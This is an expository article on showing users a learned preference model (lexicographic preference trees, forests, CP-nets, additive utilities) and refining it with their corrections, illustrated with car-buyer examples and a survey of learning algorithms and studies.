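# Showing users a learned preference model and refining it with their corrections

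## The loop and the terms it needs

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person likes from their choices. Many systems don't show users the inferred preferences, but some decision aids display them, let the person correct them, and then learn again from the choices and corrections together. This approach suits decisions among options with many properties, such as cars, timetables and product configurations.

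Suppose a program shows a car buyer two cars at a time, and the buyer picks one. The buyer makes three choices: a Honda sedan over a Ford minivan, a Honda sedan over a Ford sports car, and a Honda minivan over a Ford sports car. The program infers that make matters most to this buyer, with Honda ahead of Ford, and displays that. The buyer objects that make is irrelevant and that they chose by body type. In all three pairs the Honda also had the body type the buyer preferred, so the choices alone could not show which explanation was right. After the objection, the program drops make, puts body type first in the order sedan, minivan, sports car, and displays the new version. Both versions fit the three choices equally well, but they disagree about a Ford sedan and a Honda minivan, where the first version wrongly predicts that the buyer would pick the minivan.

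### Alternatives, comparisons and models

A property by which options differ is an attribute, and each setting it can take is a value. The running example has four attributes.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Body type | minivan, sedan, sport |
| Make | Honda, Ford |
| Price | low, medium, high |
| Transmission | automatic, manual |

An alternative is one complete option, with a value for every attribute, such as a low-priced Honda sedan with an automatic transmission. The combinatorial domain is the set of all alternatives that the values can form, which here is 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 cars. Its size grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For example, twenty attributes with only two values each give more than a million alternatives. *On learning and visualizing lexicographic preference trees* (Moussa, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of North Florida, uses a car domain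 with six attributes (buying price, maintenance price, doors, passengers, luggage space and safety). Three have four values and three have three, which makes 1,728 cars.

A comparison is a recorded choice of one alternative over another. A preference model is a compact rule that determines, for any two alternatives, which one the user prefers, including pairs the user has never seen. Recording enough comparisons to determine a full ranking is impractical. Thirty-six cars can be ranked in 36! ways, about 3.7 × 10^41, even without ties. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining rankings. Since the base-2 logarithm of 36! is about 138.1, any method of choosing comparisons needs at least 139 of them in the worst case. Few car buyers would answer that many questions, even for this small set of cars.

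So a system has to assume some structure. Suppose the buyer compares cars on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. Such a ranking is called lexicographic. In its simplest form, it depends only on the order of importance of the four attributes (4! = 24 possibilities) and the order of the values within each attribute (3! × 2! × 3! × 2! = 144 possibilities). That leaves 24 × 144 = 3,456 rankings, and the lower bound on the number of comparisons falls from 139 to 12. Moussa makes the same point with four two-valued attributes, which give 16 alternatives and some 2 × 10^13 rankings, of which 384 are lexicographic.

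If the assumption is false and a buyer's real ranking is not among the 3,456, the model will be wrong somewhere, no matter how many questions the buyer answers. Other model families make other assumptions, and some are harder to read.

### The steps

The loop runs as follows.

1. Collect choices. The system presents pairs of alternatives and records which one the user picks.
2. Learn. An algorithm looks for a preference model, within the assumed family, that agrees with as many of the comparisons as possible.
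3. Show. The system displays the model as a drawing, a table or a set of sentences, or displays the suggestions that follow from it.
4. Correct. A correction is anything the user says or does to change the model after seeing it or its suggestions. Deleting an attribute is one, and so is turning down a recommended car with a reason.
5. Learn again. The algorithm fits a new model to the comparisons and the corrections together. The two can conflict, and the designer then has to choose whether the next model must obey the correction (a hard constraint) or may break it at a cost (a soft constraint).
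6. Stop, because the user is satisfied or because the budget of questions has run out. Otherwise go back to showing the model, with further comparisons where they would help.

The buyer's correction also helps the program choose its next question. Without make in the model, the program has no reliable information about how the buyer would choose between two sedans, so it could ask the buyer to compare two that differ only in price.

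### Two simpler designs

One way to avoid the inference is to let people set the weights by hand. *LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) presents a table in which the user chooses attributes and weights, for universities say, and sees the resulting ranking. A car buyer might give price half the weight, body type a third, and so on. Wall, Das and colleagues, in *Podium*, agree that this works well when people know how much each attribute matters to them, but object that people often do not know. Someone may prefer a Toyota Camry to a Honda Civic and have no idea how to put numbers on fuel economy, horsepower and price. Such a user may end up adjusting the weights until a favourite rises to the top, so that the weights reflect little more than that favourite.

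The prototype Podium reverses the order of work. The user drags a few rows of a table into the preferred order, and the system computes weights that fit this order as closely as possible and displays them as bars. The user can then adjust the bars, or mark an attribute as deserving more or less weight, and have the system recompute the weights. This is the complete loop, but it works on a finite table. The demonstration data are 128 college football teams with 12 numerical attributes, and the user can find and check each team's row. No user will look through every configuration of a product with twenty attributes, so in a combinatorial domain the user depends much more on a readable model.

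The other simpler design asks the user questions but does not display the learned model. It is common in training AI systems on human judgments. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, compares six interfaces for this work. In the simplest, a person watches two clips of an artificial agent's behaviour and presses left or right for the better one, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". The more elaborate ones group the behaviours into clusters or break long texts into separate claims. All six show samples of the AI system's output and collect choices or rankings, but none shows the preference model learned from those answers. Shi criticizes alignment research for treating the interface as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the judgments collected.

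A car buyer in this position could notice the mistake about Hondas only when the program started recommending Honda minivans. The buyer could then correct it only by continuing to choose Ford sedans until the algorithm no longer made the mistake.

### What showing the model is meant to achieve

Designers hope the display will help users catch wrong inferences, reduce the number of questions the system needs to ask, and help people understand their own choices. These benefits are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

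A choice seldom reveals its reason, because the options usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Any human observer would guess that the student wants small classes or a liberal arts education, not that the student likes names early in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of choice treats every difference between the options as an equally good candidate for the reason, so it can easily infer the wrong one. If the model is also opaque, nobody can inspect or contest what it has inferred. A readable display lets the user do both, and the user is best placed to know the reason for the choice.

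A correction can also replace questions, because it carries more information than a comparison. Suppose the buyer states that body type comes first, in the order sedan, minivan, sport. That reduces the 3,456 lexicographic rankings to 144, a factor of 24, while four comparisons can guarantee a factor of at most 16. In experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants made 20 choices between films or between responses to moral dilemmas, and some of them also edited what the model had inferred from each choice. When the models had only a few choices to learn from, those that used the edits predicted the same person's other choices considerably better than those fitted to the choices alone, but the gap closed as choices accumulated. Editing up to three inferences after every choice also adds work, so asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily reduce a participant's effort.

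*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents an assistant that keeps a user's preferences as a short list of plain-language rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and consults the user only when its decisions get unexpectedly worse. In a study with 30 participants, people rated it as less effort than a method that asks for feedback continually. I would not treat this as strong support for showing users the model.

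In the published algorithm, the user answers questions and judges decisions but is never shown the rules. The result supports keeping an explicit model, whether or not anyone looks at it.

Helping people understand their own choices is the least tested of the three. Wall and colleagues give the example of a football fan who drags her favourite teams up the table and learns from the computed weights that those teams owe their success more to defence than attack. Another user might find that no plausible set of weights puts a favourite team on top, and conclude that the team is not very good. Both examples are hypothetical, and Wall and colleagues concede that the tool may simply confirm users' existing biases.

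This is in some tension with the hope that users will catch wrong inferences, because catching an error requires users to know what they prefer, while learning from the display requires them to have been mistaken or at least vague about it. When the buyer insists that make is irrelevant but keeps favouring Hondas, the display alone cannot settle whether the statement or the choices misrepresent what the buyer prefers.

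The film experiment shows that the aims can diverge, since people can be happier with a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better. It measured held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in learning that the model predicts correctly, and endorsement, the user's own judgment that the model describes them. Among participants who could affirm or remove each inference, the edits did not measurably change held-out accuracy (−0.7 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero), but these participants clearly preferred the profile that included their edits. On moral dilemmas, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.5 points.

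### ILPref, a prototype of the whole loop

Before any of these experiments, Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012) proposed in *Explaining Qualitative Preference Models* that a system should explain a preference by the criteria that decided it, and that users could give their own explanations, which the system would use to update its model. A qualitative preference model orders options without giving them numerical scores.

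*Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (Allen, Moussa and Liu, 2019) presents ILPref, a prototype that implements the full loop for combinatorial domains. ILPref asks the user to choose between two cars, learns a lexicographic model from the answers, displays the model, collects feedback on it and learns again, until the user ends the process. The four-page paper appeared in May 2019 at FLAIRS, a Florida conference on artificial intelligence. Moussa's thesis, from April 2019, contains much of the groundwork. It describes a web-based system with three phases. Users choose between cars in what the thesis calls games, an algorithm learns a model, and the system draws the model in one of several formats. Moussa wanted the system to help people understand their own preferences, but left real-world testing for later. The learning experiments in the thesis use choices produced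 by randomly generated models rather than by people.

Allen, Moussa and Liu also left a user study to future work, and none seems to have followed. A bibliography of Xudong Liu, the senior author, runs to 2025. Its later titles on preferences, from 2020 and 2021, are about clustering preference models and about probabilistic versions of them. From 2022 on, the titles are about medical images, engines and air quality. The list is incomplete (the ILPref paper itself is missing), so it could also be missing a small study, but the follow-up work does not suggest there was one. In *Clustering Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees (Student Abstract)*, Allen, Liu and colleagues (2021) grouped up to 10,000 models learned from a standard car dataset, with no human participants, and said that interactive visualisation of the clusters was still to be explored.

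The missing study matters most for the last step of the loop. ILPref stops when the user is satisfied, so the user's endorsement is the test of the model. The film experiment makes that test look risky, because a satisfied user may end up with a model that predicts no better than the one before the corrections. Nobody has measured how often this would happen with ILPref.

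## Choosing a preference model the user can read

The designer chooses a model family before any learning, because that choice determines what the system can display and what the user can change. The buyer in the running example could delete the car's make from the program's model because the model represented make separately. A neural network would have had no single number for the preference for Hondas that the buyer could delete.

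Four families suit combinatorial domains and are readable to different degrees: lexicographic preference trees (LP-trees), forests of such trees, CP-nets and additive utilities.

### Lexicographic preference trees

An LP-tree is a lexicographic ranking laid out as a tree. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* uses three conditions to define an LP-tree over attributes X₁ to Xₚ, where each Xᵢ has a finite set of values Dᵢ.

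- Every node except the leaves carries one attribute Xᵢ and a strict ranking of the values in Dᵢ.
- The node has one branch for each value, running from the best on the left to the worst on the right.
- No attribute appears twice on the same path from the root to a leaf.

Each alternative follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf. The user prefers the alternative whose leaf lies further to the left, and is indifferent between two alternatives that share a leaf. A program can therefore compare two alternatives by following both from the root to the first node where they take different branches. The ranking at that node determines which one the user prefers.

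*Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2016) gives an example of a preference tree for cars. The root is body type, in the order minivan, sedan, sport. Minivans are then ranked by make (Honda, then Ford), sedans by price (medium, low, high), and sport cars by transmission (manual, then automatic). A medium-priced automatic Ford sedan ranks above a high-priced manual Honda sedan because price is the only attribute on the sedan branch, so make and transmission have no effect. The tree has only seven leaves for 36 cars, so many cars tie, whereas a complete tree, with every attribute on every path, would leave no ties.

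LP-trees come in three main types.

In the UIUP type (unconditional importance, unconditional preference), the order of the attributes and the order of the values are the same for every alternative. The tree then shrinks to a list with one line per attribute, such as "body type: sedan, minivan, sport".

The UICP type (unconditional importance, conditional preference) ranks the attributes in one fixed order of importance, but the preferred order of an attribute's values can depend on the values of more important attributes. For example, a buyer might want an automatic transmission in a sedan and a manual one in a sports car. The model can still be shown as a list, with a small table beside each attribute whose value order varies.

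In the CICP type (conditional importance, conditional preference), even the order of attributes can vary. *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues) describes a computer shopper who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, colour matters more than the DVD drive, and the shopper prefers yellow to black to avoid being seen at a meeting with a bland machine. Among desktops, the drive matters more than colour, and the shopper prefers black because a yellow box is tiring to look at all day. A single list can't represent these preferences because the order of colour and drive depends on the type of computer. The car tree above looks similar, but no two of its attributes ever switch order, so it can be reduced to a list with some blank entries.

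The richer types take more questions to learn because they allow more rankings. The 3,456 lexicographic rankings counted earlier for the 36 cars are all of the UIUP type. In a UICP model with the order body type, make, price, transmission, the tables hold 1 + 3 + 6 + 18 = 28 separate rankings of values, which allows 3! × (2!)³ × (3!)⁶ × (2!)¹⁸, or about 5.9 × 10¹¹, possibilities. The totals in the table cover all 24 attribute orders, and each type includes the one above it.

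| Type | Complete rankings of the 36 cars | Minimum number of comparisons in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| UIUP | 3,456 | 12 |
| UICP | about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 48 |
| CICP | about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 54 |
| Any ranking | about 3.7 × 10⁴¹ | 139 |

The gap in the number of questions needed widens quickly as attributes are added. For two-valued attributes, Booth and colleagues prove that a well-chosen series of questions can reach the theoretical minimum. With ten such attributes, that minimum is about 32 questions for a UIUP model and about 1,045 for a UICP model.

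A UIUP list is also much smaller than a complete CICP tree. For twenty two-valued attributes, the list has twenty lines and the tree has more than a million nodes. Liu and Truszczynski keep UICP tables small by letting each attribute depend on only one or a few others.

Computation is easy for all three types. Comparing two alternatives takes at most one step per attribute, and the leftmost path leads to the best alternative. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) shows that a program can also quickly count the alternatives that rank above a given one. A display could therefore show the buyer that a car ranks fifth out of 36.

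In a UIUP list, the user can move an attribute up or down and reorder its values. ILPref, the prototype of the full loop, accepts corrections only to UIUP lists. In its demonstration, the user objects that buying price should matter more than the number of passengers, and that a medium buying price is better than a low one. An objection such as "price matters more than make" is ambiguous in a CICP tree, because it might apply to every car or only to the branch on the screen.

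What an LP-tree cannot express is a trade-off in which several small advantages outweigh one large one. Suppose a buyer's choices follow these points.

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Body type | sedan 4, minivan 1, sport 0 |
| Make | Honda 2, Ford 0 |
| Price | low 2, medium 1, high 0 |
| Transmission | automatic 2, manual 0 |

Other things equal, this buyer prefers a sedan. But a high-priced manual Ford sedan gets 4 points and a low-priced automatic Honda minivan gets 7, so the buyer takes the minivan. No LP-tree can reproduce these choices, because the attribute at the root overrides all the others, and no attribute does that for this buyer. With body type at the root, every sedan would have to beat every minivan. With make at the root, every Honda would have to beat every Ford, but a high-priced manual Honda sports car (2 points) loses to a low-priced automatic Ford sedan (8 points).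 Price and transmission fail in the same way.

Fargier and Mengin allow a node to carry several attributes, with a ranking of their combinations. The model can then represent any ranking, since a single node can hold all the attributes. But that node would be the full ranked list of 36 cars, which the model was supposed to replace.

### Forests of LP-trees

An LP-forest is a set of LP-trees with a voting rule that combines their rankings. It can express the trade-off above. Suppose a forest has four trees, each with a different attribute at the root and the buyer's favourite values on the left. The trees with make, price and transmission at the root rank the Honda minivan first, and only the tree with body type at the root ranks the Ford sedan first, so the minivan wins by three votes to one. Liu and Truszczynski found that forests were generally more accurate than single trees.

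Simple majority voting may not yield a ranking. Suppose three trees have body type at the root, with the orders minivan > sedan > sport, sedan > sport > minivan, and sport > minivan > sedan. Then minivans beat sedans, sedans beat sports cars, and sports cars beat minivans, each by two votes to one, so there is no best car.

Voting rules based on scores avoid such circles. The Borda rule adds up the points a car gets for its position in each tree. Comparing two cars is still quick, but finding the car with the highest total is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in time polynomial in the size of the forest.

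Forests are also harder to correct. The user can read each tree, but the prediction depends on a vote across all of them. ILPref displays only a few representative trees from a large forest, so a user could fix one and see no change in the recommendations because the hidden trees still outvote it.

### CP-nets

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) defines a CP-net (conditional preference network) as a graph of the attributes, with an arrow from one to another when the preferred value of the second depends on the first. Each attribute has a table that ranks its values for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on. A CP-net does not include an order of importance for the attributes. In one of the paper's examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

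Every entry holds only when other things are equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one for their living room. He meant only tables of similar height, wood and price.

This caution makes the statements natural but leaves some comparisons undecided. If a buyer prefers Honda to Ford and a low price to a high one, other things equal, the CP-net does not determine whether the buyer would take an expensive Honda or a cheap Ford. Fargier and Mengin describe a traveller who prefers city 3 to city 1 and flying to driving, but would rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3. Stating that trade-off requires comparing options that differ in two attributes, but each entry of a CP-net compares options that differ in only one. So a CP-net is often not a full preference model, which would cover every pair of options.

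The tables can also grow large. If an attribute depends on ten two-valued attributes, its table needs 1,024 rows, even when the rule is as simple as "automatic if all ten extras are included, otherwise manual".

Comparing two cars is the hard part, because the program has to find a chain of cars from one to the other in which each step changes a single attribute for the worse. For two-valued attributes this is quick if the arrows form a tree, or any other network that has no loops even when their direction is ignored. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018), by Lukasiewicz and Malizia, proves that the comparison is NP-hard for some networks in which no attribute depends on more than three others. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2008), by Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, shows that it is PSPACE-complete if the arrows can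 run in circles. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder problems. Finding the best car is easy if there are no circles, because the program can go through the attributes in the direction of the arrows and pick the top value each time.

A user could correct a CP-net one row at a time, in ordinary sentences such as "for a sports car I prefer manual". The danger lies in adding arrows. Suppose a buyer enters four statements:

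- with an automatic transmission, Honda over Ford;
- with a manual one, Ford over Honda;
- in a Honda, manual over automatic;
- in a Ford, automatic over manual.

Suppose a user prefers an automatic Honda to an automatic Ford, an automatic Ford to a manual Ford, a manual Ford to a manual Honda, and a manual Honda to an automatic Honda. Each preference sounds reasonable, but together they rank the automatic Honda above itself. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that detecting such contradictions in a CP-net is PSPACE-complete in general. An editor can prevent them by refusing any dependency arrow that would complete a cycle, since a CP-net without cycles is always consistent. ILPref's designers planned to add CP-nets, but their prototype supports only LP-trees and forests.

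### Additive utilities

An additive utility gives each value of each attribute a score and adds the scores: u(o) = u₁(o₁) + … + uₚ(oₚ), where oᵢ is alternative o's value for attribute i. Many systems write each term as a weight for the attribute times a score for the value. The point table above is an additive utility with ten numbers. Comparing two cars takes two sums, and the best car has the highest-scoring value of every attribute.

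Additive utilities can express trade-offs and can also represent every UIUP ranking. For example, if the values of each attribute are numbered from 0 for the worst, and b, m, p and t are the numbers for body type, make, price and transmission, then the score 12b + 6m + 2p + t ranks the cars lexicographically. One step in body type adds 12 to the score, while the other three attributes together add at most 11.

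A weighted sum cannot express a preference that depends on another attribute. Suppose a buyer prefers Honda to Ford among sedans but Ford to Honda among sports cars, other things equal. Honda's score would have to be both higher and lower than Ford's, which is impossible. A UICP tree or a CP-net can express this preference with one extra row. An additive model needs a separate score for each combination of body type and make, and the number of scores multiplies as more attributes interact.

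Ten numbers are quick to read but hard to judge. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpreting the weights is not trivial even in a simple weighted sum. A weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies, so "price: 0.4" means little unless the user knows that scale. The effect of an edit is also hard to foresee. If the buyer in the example raises the score for sedans from 4 to 8, perhaps wanting them to count for a bit more, every sedan now beats every other car, because the best minivan has only 7 points.

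### What readability costs in accuracy

Black-box models can fit both trade-offs and dependencies, so one might expect a readable model to predict worse. The most direct evidence on this comes from regression trees, which are readable but not LP-trees. *DT-PBO* (Leenders, Quadt and colleagues, 2025) learns such a tree from comparisons. Each node splits the alternatives on one attribute, and each leaf has a score, so the best leaf can be anywhere in the tree.

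Leenders and colleagues tested their tree model on real rankings in which each person had ordered ten kinds of sushi. On held-out data, the tree predicted 88.8% of preferences correctly, and a Gaussian process, a standard black-box model, predicted 89.5%. In a second test, the task was to judge which of two synthetic patient messages was more urgent. The tree, using features extracted by a language model, reached 69.9%, against 65.0% for the language model on its own and 73% for the best fine-tuned model in earlier work. The loss in accuracy on these two datasets was small, from under one to about three percentage points. But they had to prune the patient-message tree to make its drawing readable. They also report that the method struggles with smooth preference functions of more than seven attributes, and many configurable products have more than that.

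The study by Quadt and colleagues (October 2026) uses the same kind of tree to guide a search for good designs. The search algorithm generates candidate designs with two to five conflicting objectives, collects judgments of which of two designs is better, updates the tree, and concentrates on the region that the tree scores highest. The search included four rounds of questions, each with as many questions as there were objectives, for a total of 8 to 20 answers. The answers came from artificial decision-makers, which are formulas that rate designs. Five types of formula and 21 benchmark problems, most at three different numbers of objectives, made 265 test cases, each run 50 times.

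The comparison methods were a black-box search with a Gaussian process and DT-EMOA, an interpretable method whose tree uses the differences between two designs. DT-EMOA's tree can explain a single choice but does not show which designs are best overall. The table counts the cases in which the readable tree did significantly better, no differently or significantly worse.

| Rival | Best design found | Average of the final set |
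|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 153 better, 84 no different, 28 worse | 55 better, 75 no different, 135 worse |
| DT-EMOA | 238 better, 23 no different, 4 worse | 64 better, 107 no different, 94 worse |

With two objectives, the readable tree and the Gaussian process performed about equally. As the number of objectives grew, the results for the average design and the best design diverged more. Quadt and colleagues also compared each method with the same kind of search without preference information. With four objectives, the readable tree improved the average design by 41% but made the best one 7% worse. The Gaussian process improved the average by 48% but made the best design 76% worse, and DT-EMOA improved the average by 43% but made the best design 131% worse.

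The readable tree narrowed the search less, so its final set was broader and more often contained the favourite. This does not show that it modelled the decision-makers' preferences better. The search that asked no questions did best by the same measure, but it leaves the user with the widest set to choose from. The study measured the quality of the designs found, not how well the tree predicts choices, and no person read or corrected a tree. It supports readable models by showing that a tree can guide a search about as usefully as a black box, though their strengths differ.

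One of its examples shows how a readable rule can mislead a user. In a car-safety problem, the artificial decision-maker's objectives were low weight, low deceleration in a crash and little intrusion into the cabin. After 12 answers, the tree's best leaf required a weight of *at least* 1,676 kg. Heavier designs did better on the other two objectives, so the rule was a reasonable guide to good designs. But a user who read it as a description of their taste would object that they want a light car, and deleting the rule could make the recommendations worse.

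### Whether people decide lexicographically

Designers of LP-trees also argue that the trees resemble human decision-making. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* describes LP-trees, forests and CP-nets as "intuitive, cognitively plausible, and predictive with high accuracy", and supports this with two citations rather than an experiment. Liu and Truszczynski likewise mention the argument that such models are closer than numerical ones to how people express preferences. They converted public classification datasets, on subjects such as mushrooms, wine and credit approval, into pairs, and their models' accuracy on these pairs was often above 85%. These results show that lexicographic rules can fit many kinds of data compactly, but they are not evidence about how people choose.

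Other researchers make a different assumption about people. Four of the five formulas in the Quadt study follow a model based on psychological research and meant to imitate human decision-makers. Two of these formulas allow trade-offs readily, and the other two allow them only to a limited degree. That study does not test the assumption on people either.

The argument also conflates how people talk about preferences with how they choose. Hansson's remark about tables is a good reason to think that "other things equal" statements are easy to read and correct, but not that a person choosing between two real cars checks body type and ignores everything else. A model that matches the way people talk can therefore be easy to read and still predict their choices badly.

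A designer can check this for an individual user with a few questions. If a buyer ranks sedans first, the designer can offer a choice between a high-priced manual Ford sedan and a low-priced automatic Honda minivan. If the buyer takes the minivan, an LP-tree headed by body type cannot represent that trade-off. Taking the sedan is consistent with an LP-tree, but also with a weighted sum that gives body type a large weight. The designer can then offer a Honda and a Ford that are otherwise identical, once as sedans and once as sports cars. If the buyer chooses a different make the second time, neither the weighted sum nor the UIUP list fits that buyer. People sometimes answer carelessly, so it helps to repeat each question with different cars before ruling out a family of preference models.

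## Learning a first model from the user's choices

After choosing a model family, the designer needs an algorithm that finds the member that best fits the user's comparisons. For LP-trees, the simplest option is a greedy algorithm, which builds the tree from the root downwards and never revises a decision. Liu and Truszczynski use the following steps for trees with one fixed order of attributes.

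1. For each attribute, find the order of values that decides the most comparisons correctly. An attribute decides a comparison if the two alternatives have different values for it.
2. Put the attribute with the most correct decisions in the next free position.
3. Set aside every comparison that this attribute decides, rightly or wrongly, because attributes further down can no longer affect it.
4. Repeat with the remaining attributes and comparisons until no comparisons are left.

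Suppose a new car buyer makes six choices.

| | Chosen car | Rejected car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minivan, Honda, medium, automatic | sedan, Honda, medium, automatic |
| 2 | minivan, Ford, high, manual | sport, Honda, low, automatic |
| 3 | sedan, Ford, low, automatic | sport, Ford, low, manual |
| 4 | sedan, Honda, medium, automatic | sedan, Ford, high, automatic |
| 5 | minivan, Ford, medium, automatic | minivan, Honda, low, automatic |
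| 6 | minivan, Honda, low, manual | sedan, Ford, medium, automatic |

The price differs in comparisons 2, 4, 5 and 6. In these, the buyer chooses high over low, medium over high, medium over low, and low over medium. No ranking of the prices fits all four choices, and the best one (medium, then high, then low) fits three. Repeating this count for every attribute gives these scores.

| Attribute | Best order of values | Right | Wrong |
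|---|---|---|---|
| Body type | minivan, sedan, sport | 4 | 0 |
| Price | medium, high, low | 3 | 1 |
| Transmission | manual, automatic | 2 | 1 |
| Make | either | 2 | 2 |

The algorithm puts body type at the root and sets aside comparisons 1, 2, 3 and 6. Price correctly predicts both remaining choices if medium is the preferred price. Make predicts only one, because the buyer chooses the Honda in comparison 4 and the Ford in comparison 5. Transmission predicts neither, because it does not differ between the cars in either comparison. The algorithm therefore puts price second. The tree now fits all six choices, so the algorithm stops.

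### What the choices leave open

The model fits the buyer's choices perfectly, but the data don't support every part of it. Once body type has decided comparison 2, the choices contain no information about whether the buyer prefers a low price to a high one. The tree still needs a strict order of prices, so the algorithm has to choose arbitrarily which of the two comes second. A drawing of the finished tree would then show "medium, low, high" as if the algorithm had learned the whole order.

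This tree does not include make or transmission, so it treats cars that differ only in those attributes as equally good, although the buyer has not expressed that indifference. Some other learners return a list of all four attributes, so they have to assign a position and a favourite value to transmission, and a favourite value to make, without evidence.

Of the 3,456 complete lexicographic rankings of the 36 cars, 24 fit all six choices. All 24 give body type the same role, rank medium as the best price, and place price above make. They differ on whether low or high price is better, which make is better, which transmission is better, and whether transmission comes before price, between price and make, or last (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24).

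These 24 rankings all order 480 of the 630 possible pairs of cars the same way, but in 432 of those pairs the two cars have different body types. If the buyer has already settled on a minivan, the model is least reliable for the remaining choice, because the rankings agree on only 16 of the 66 pairs of minivans.

With richer trees, even more rules can fit the same choices. If the preferred make can depend on the body type, the rule "Honda for sedans, Ford for minivans" explains comparisons 4 and 5 just as well as price does. The greedy algorithm would have to break the tie arbitrarily, and could show the buyer a specific rule with only one choice supporting each half.

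Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that the usual practice of returning a single model is too narrow in such cases.

*Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) points out that a greedy learner picks one of many models consistent with the data, and that its pick is likely to be poor when there are few observations. The paper's alternative is to combine the votes of many consistent models. Its voting methods predicted better than more than half of the models that a greedy learner could have returned. One method samples consistent models and takes a weighted vote, which leaves no single model to display. The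 other groups attributes into levels of importance, and any order within a level fits the data. A display could show these levels, so the user would see that the order within a level is unsettled. However, the method assumes that each attribute has two values and that the system already knows which is better.

The system could also ask more questions. In the example, five well-chosen comparisons would reduce the 24 rankings to one if the buyer decides lexicographically and answers consistently. A buyer who sees the model could settle some of the same points by correcting it.

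### Exact and genetic learners

The greedy algorithm can also miss a list that fits the choices better. Moussa gives an example with ten comparisons of cars that differ in price, colour and model. Price decides six comparisons correctly and three wrongly, while model decides five correctly and none wrongly. The greedy algorithm puts price first because price decides the most comparisons correctly, and the resulting list gets seven right. A list with model first, then colour, then price gets nine right. No list could get all ten, because the buyer once chose a cheap white Nissan over an expensive white Nissan and once did the reverse.

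Liu and Truszczynski's scoring rule causes this error because it counts correct decisions and ignores mistakes. An older greedy rule, which Yaman and colleagues used as a baseline, picks the attribute that makes the fewest mistakes. In Moussa's example, it would start with the model attribute and reach nine. It is also guaranteed to find a perfectly consistent list if one exists, at least when the attributes have two values and the better value is known. However, an attribute that never differs in the recorded comparisons makes no mistakes, so the rule could put it first without any evidence.

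Finding the LP-tree that fits the most comparisons is NP-hard for all the types of tree described above. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, nevertheless use dynamic programming to solve the problem exactly for UIUP lists with a moderate number of attributes. Dynamic programming solves small subproblems once and reuses the answers.

Their method relies on the fact that the comparisons still undecided after a group of attributes depend on which attributes are in the group, and not on their order. If body type and price are the top two attributes, for example, comparisons in which the cars have the same body type and the same price pass down to the third attribute, whichever of the two comes first. The program therefore needs only the best score for each set of attributes S:

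T(S) = max over X in S of [T(S without X) + C(X, S without X)].

Here X is the lowest attribute in the set. C(X, R) is the largest number of comparisons that X can decide correctly among those in which the two alternatives agree on every attribute in R.

In the six-comparison example, body type alone scores 4 and price alone scores 3. If the program puts body type above price, price decides comparisons 4 and 5, both correctly, for a total of 4 + 2 = 6. If it puts price above body type, body type decides comparisons 1 and 3, both correctly, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5. The program therefore keeps body type above price, and it never has to reconsider that order when it adds make or transmission below.

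With ten attributes, the program examines 1,024 sets instead of 3,628,800 orders. For n attributes with at most x values each and m comparisons, the running time grows in proportion to n · 2ⁿ · (m + x² · 2ˣ). This is still exponential in the number of attributes, and Moussa puts the practical limit at about 26. But the running time grows only linearly with the number of comparisons, so large sets of choices are not a problem.

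Moussa and Liu also tested a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random lists as candidate models and scores each by the number of comparisons it decides correctly. It then makes two new lists from each of the best 50, one by shuffling the order of the attributes and the other by shuffling the values of a single attribute. The algorithm repeats this process for 100 generations.

Moussa and Liu compared the three learners on a domain of ten attributes with five values each, which makes almost ten million alternatives. They generated between 1,000 and a million choices from a random list and reversed 15% of them to imitate human error. They trained the learners on 80% of the choices and tested them on the rest. The exact learner had the highest held-out accuracy, the genetic algorithm was within one percentage point of it, and the greedy algorithm had the lowest. The exact learner was also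 faster than the genetic algorithm at every dataset size. The greedy algorithm was the fastest until the datasets became very large.

Moussa's thesis includes results for smaller sets of choices, using the car domain with six attributes. After 200 comparisons, the genetic algorithm correctly predicted 96.5% of unseen choices and the greedy algorithm 79.5%. After 1,000 comparisons, they predicted 99.0% and 89.8%. These tests favour lexicographic learners because a lexicographic list generated the choices, so a near-perfect lexicographic model existed. Most car buyers would also make far fewer than 200 comparisons.

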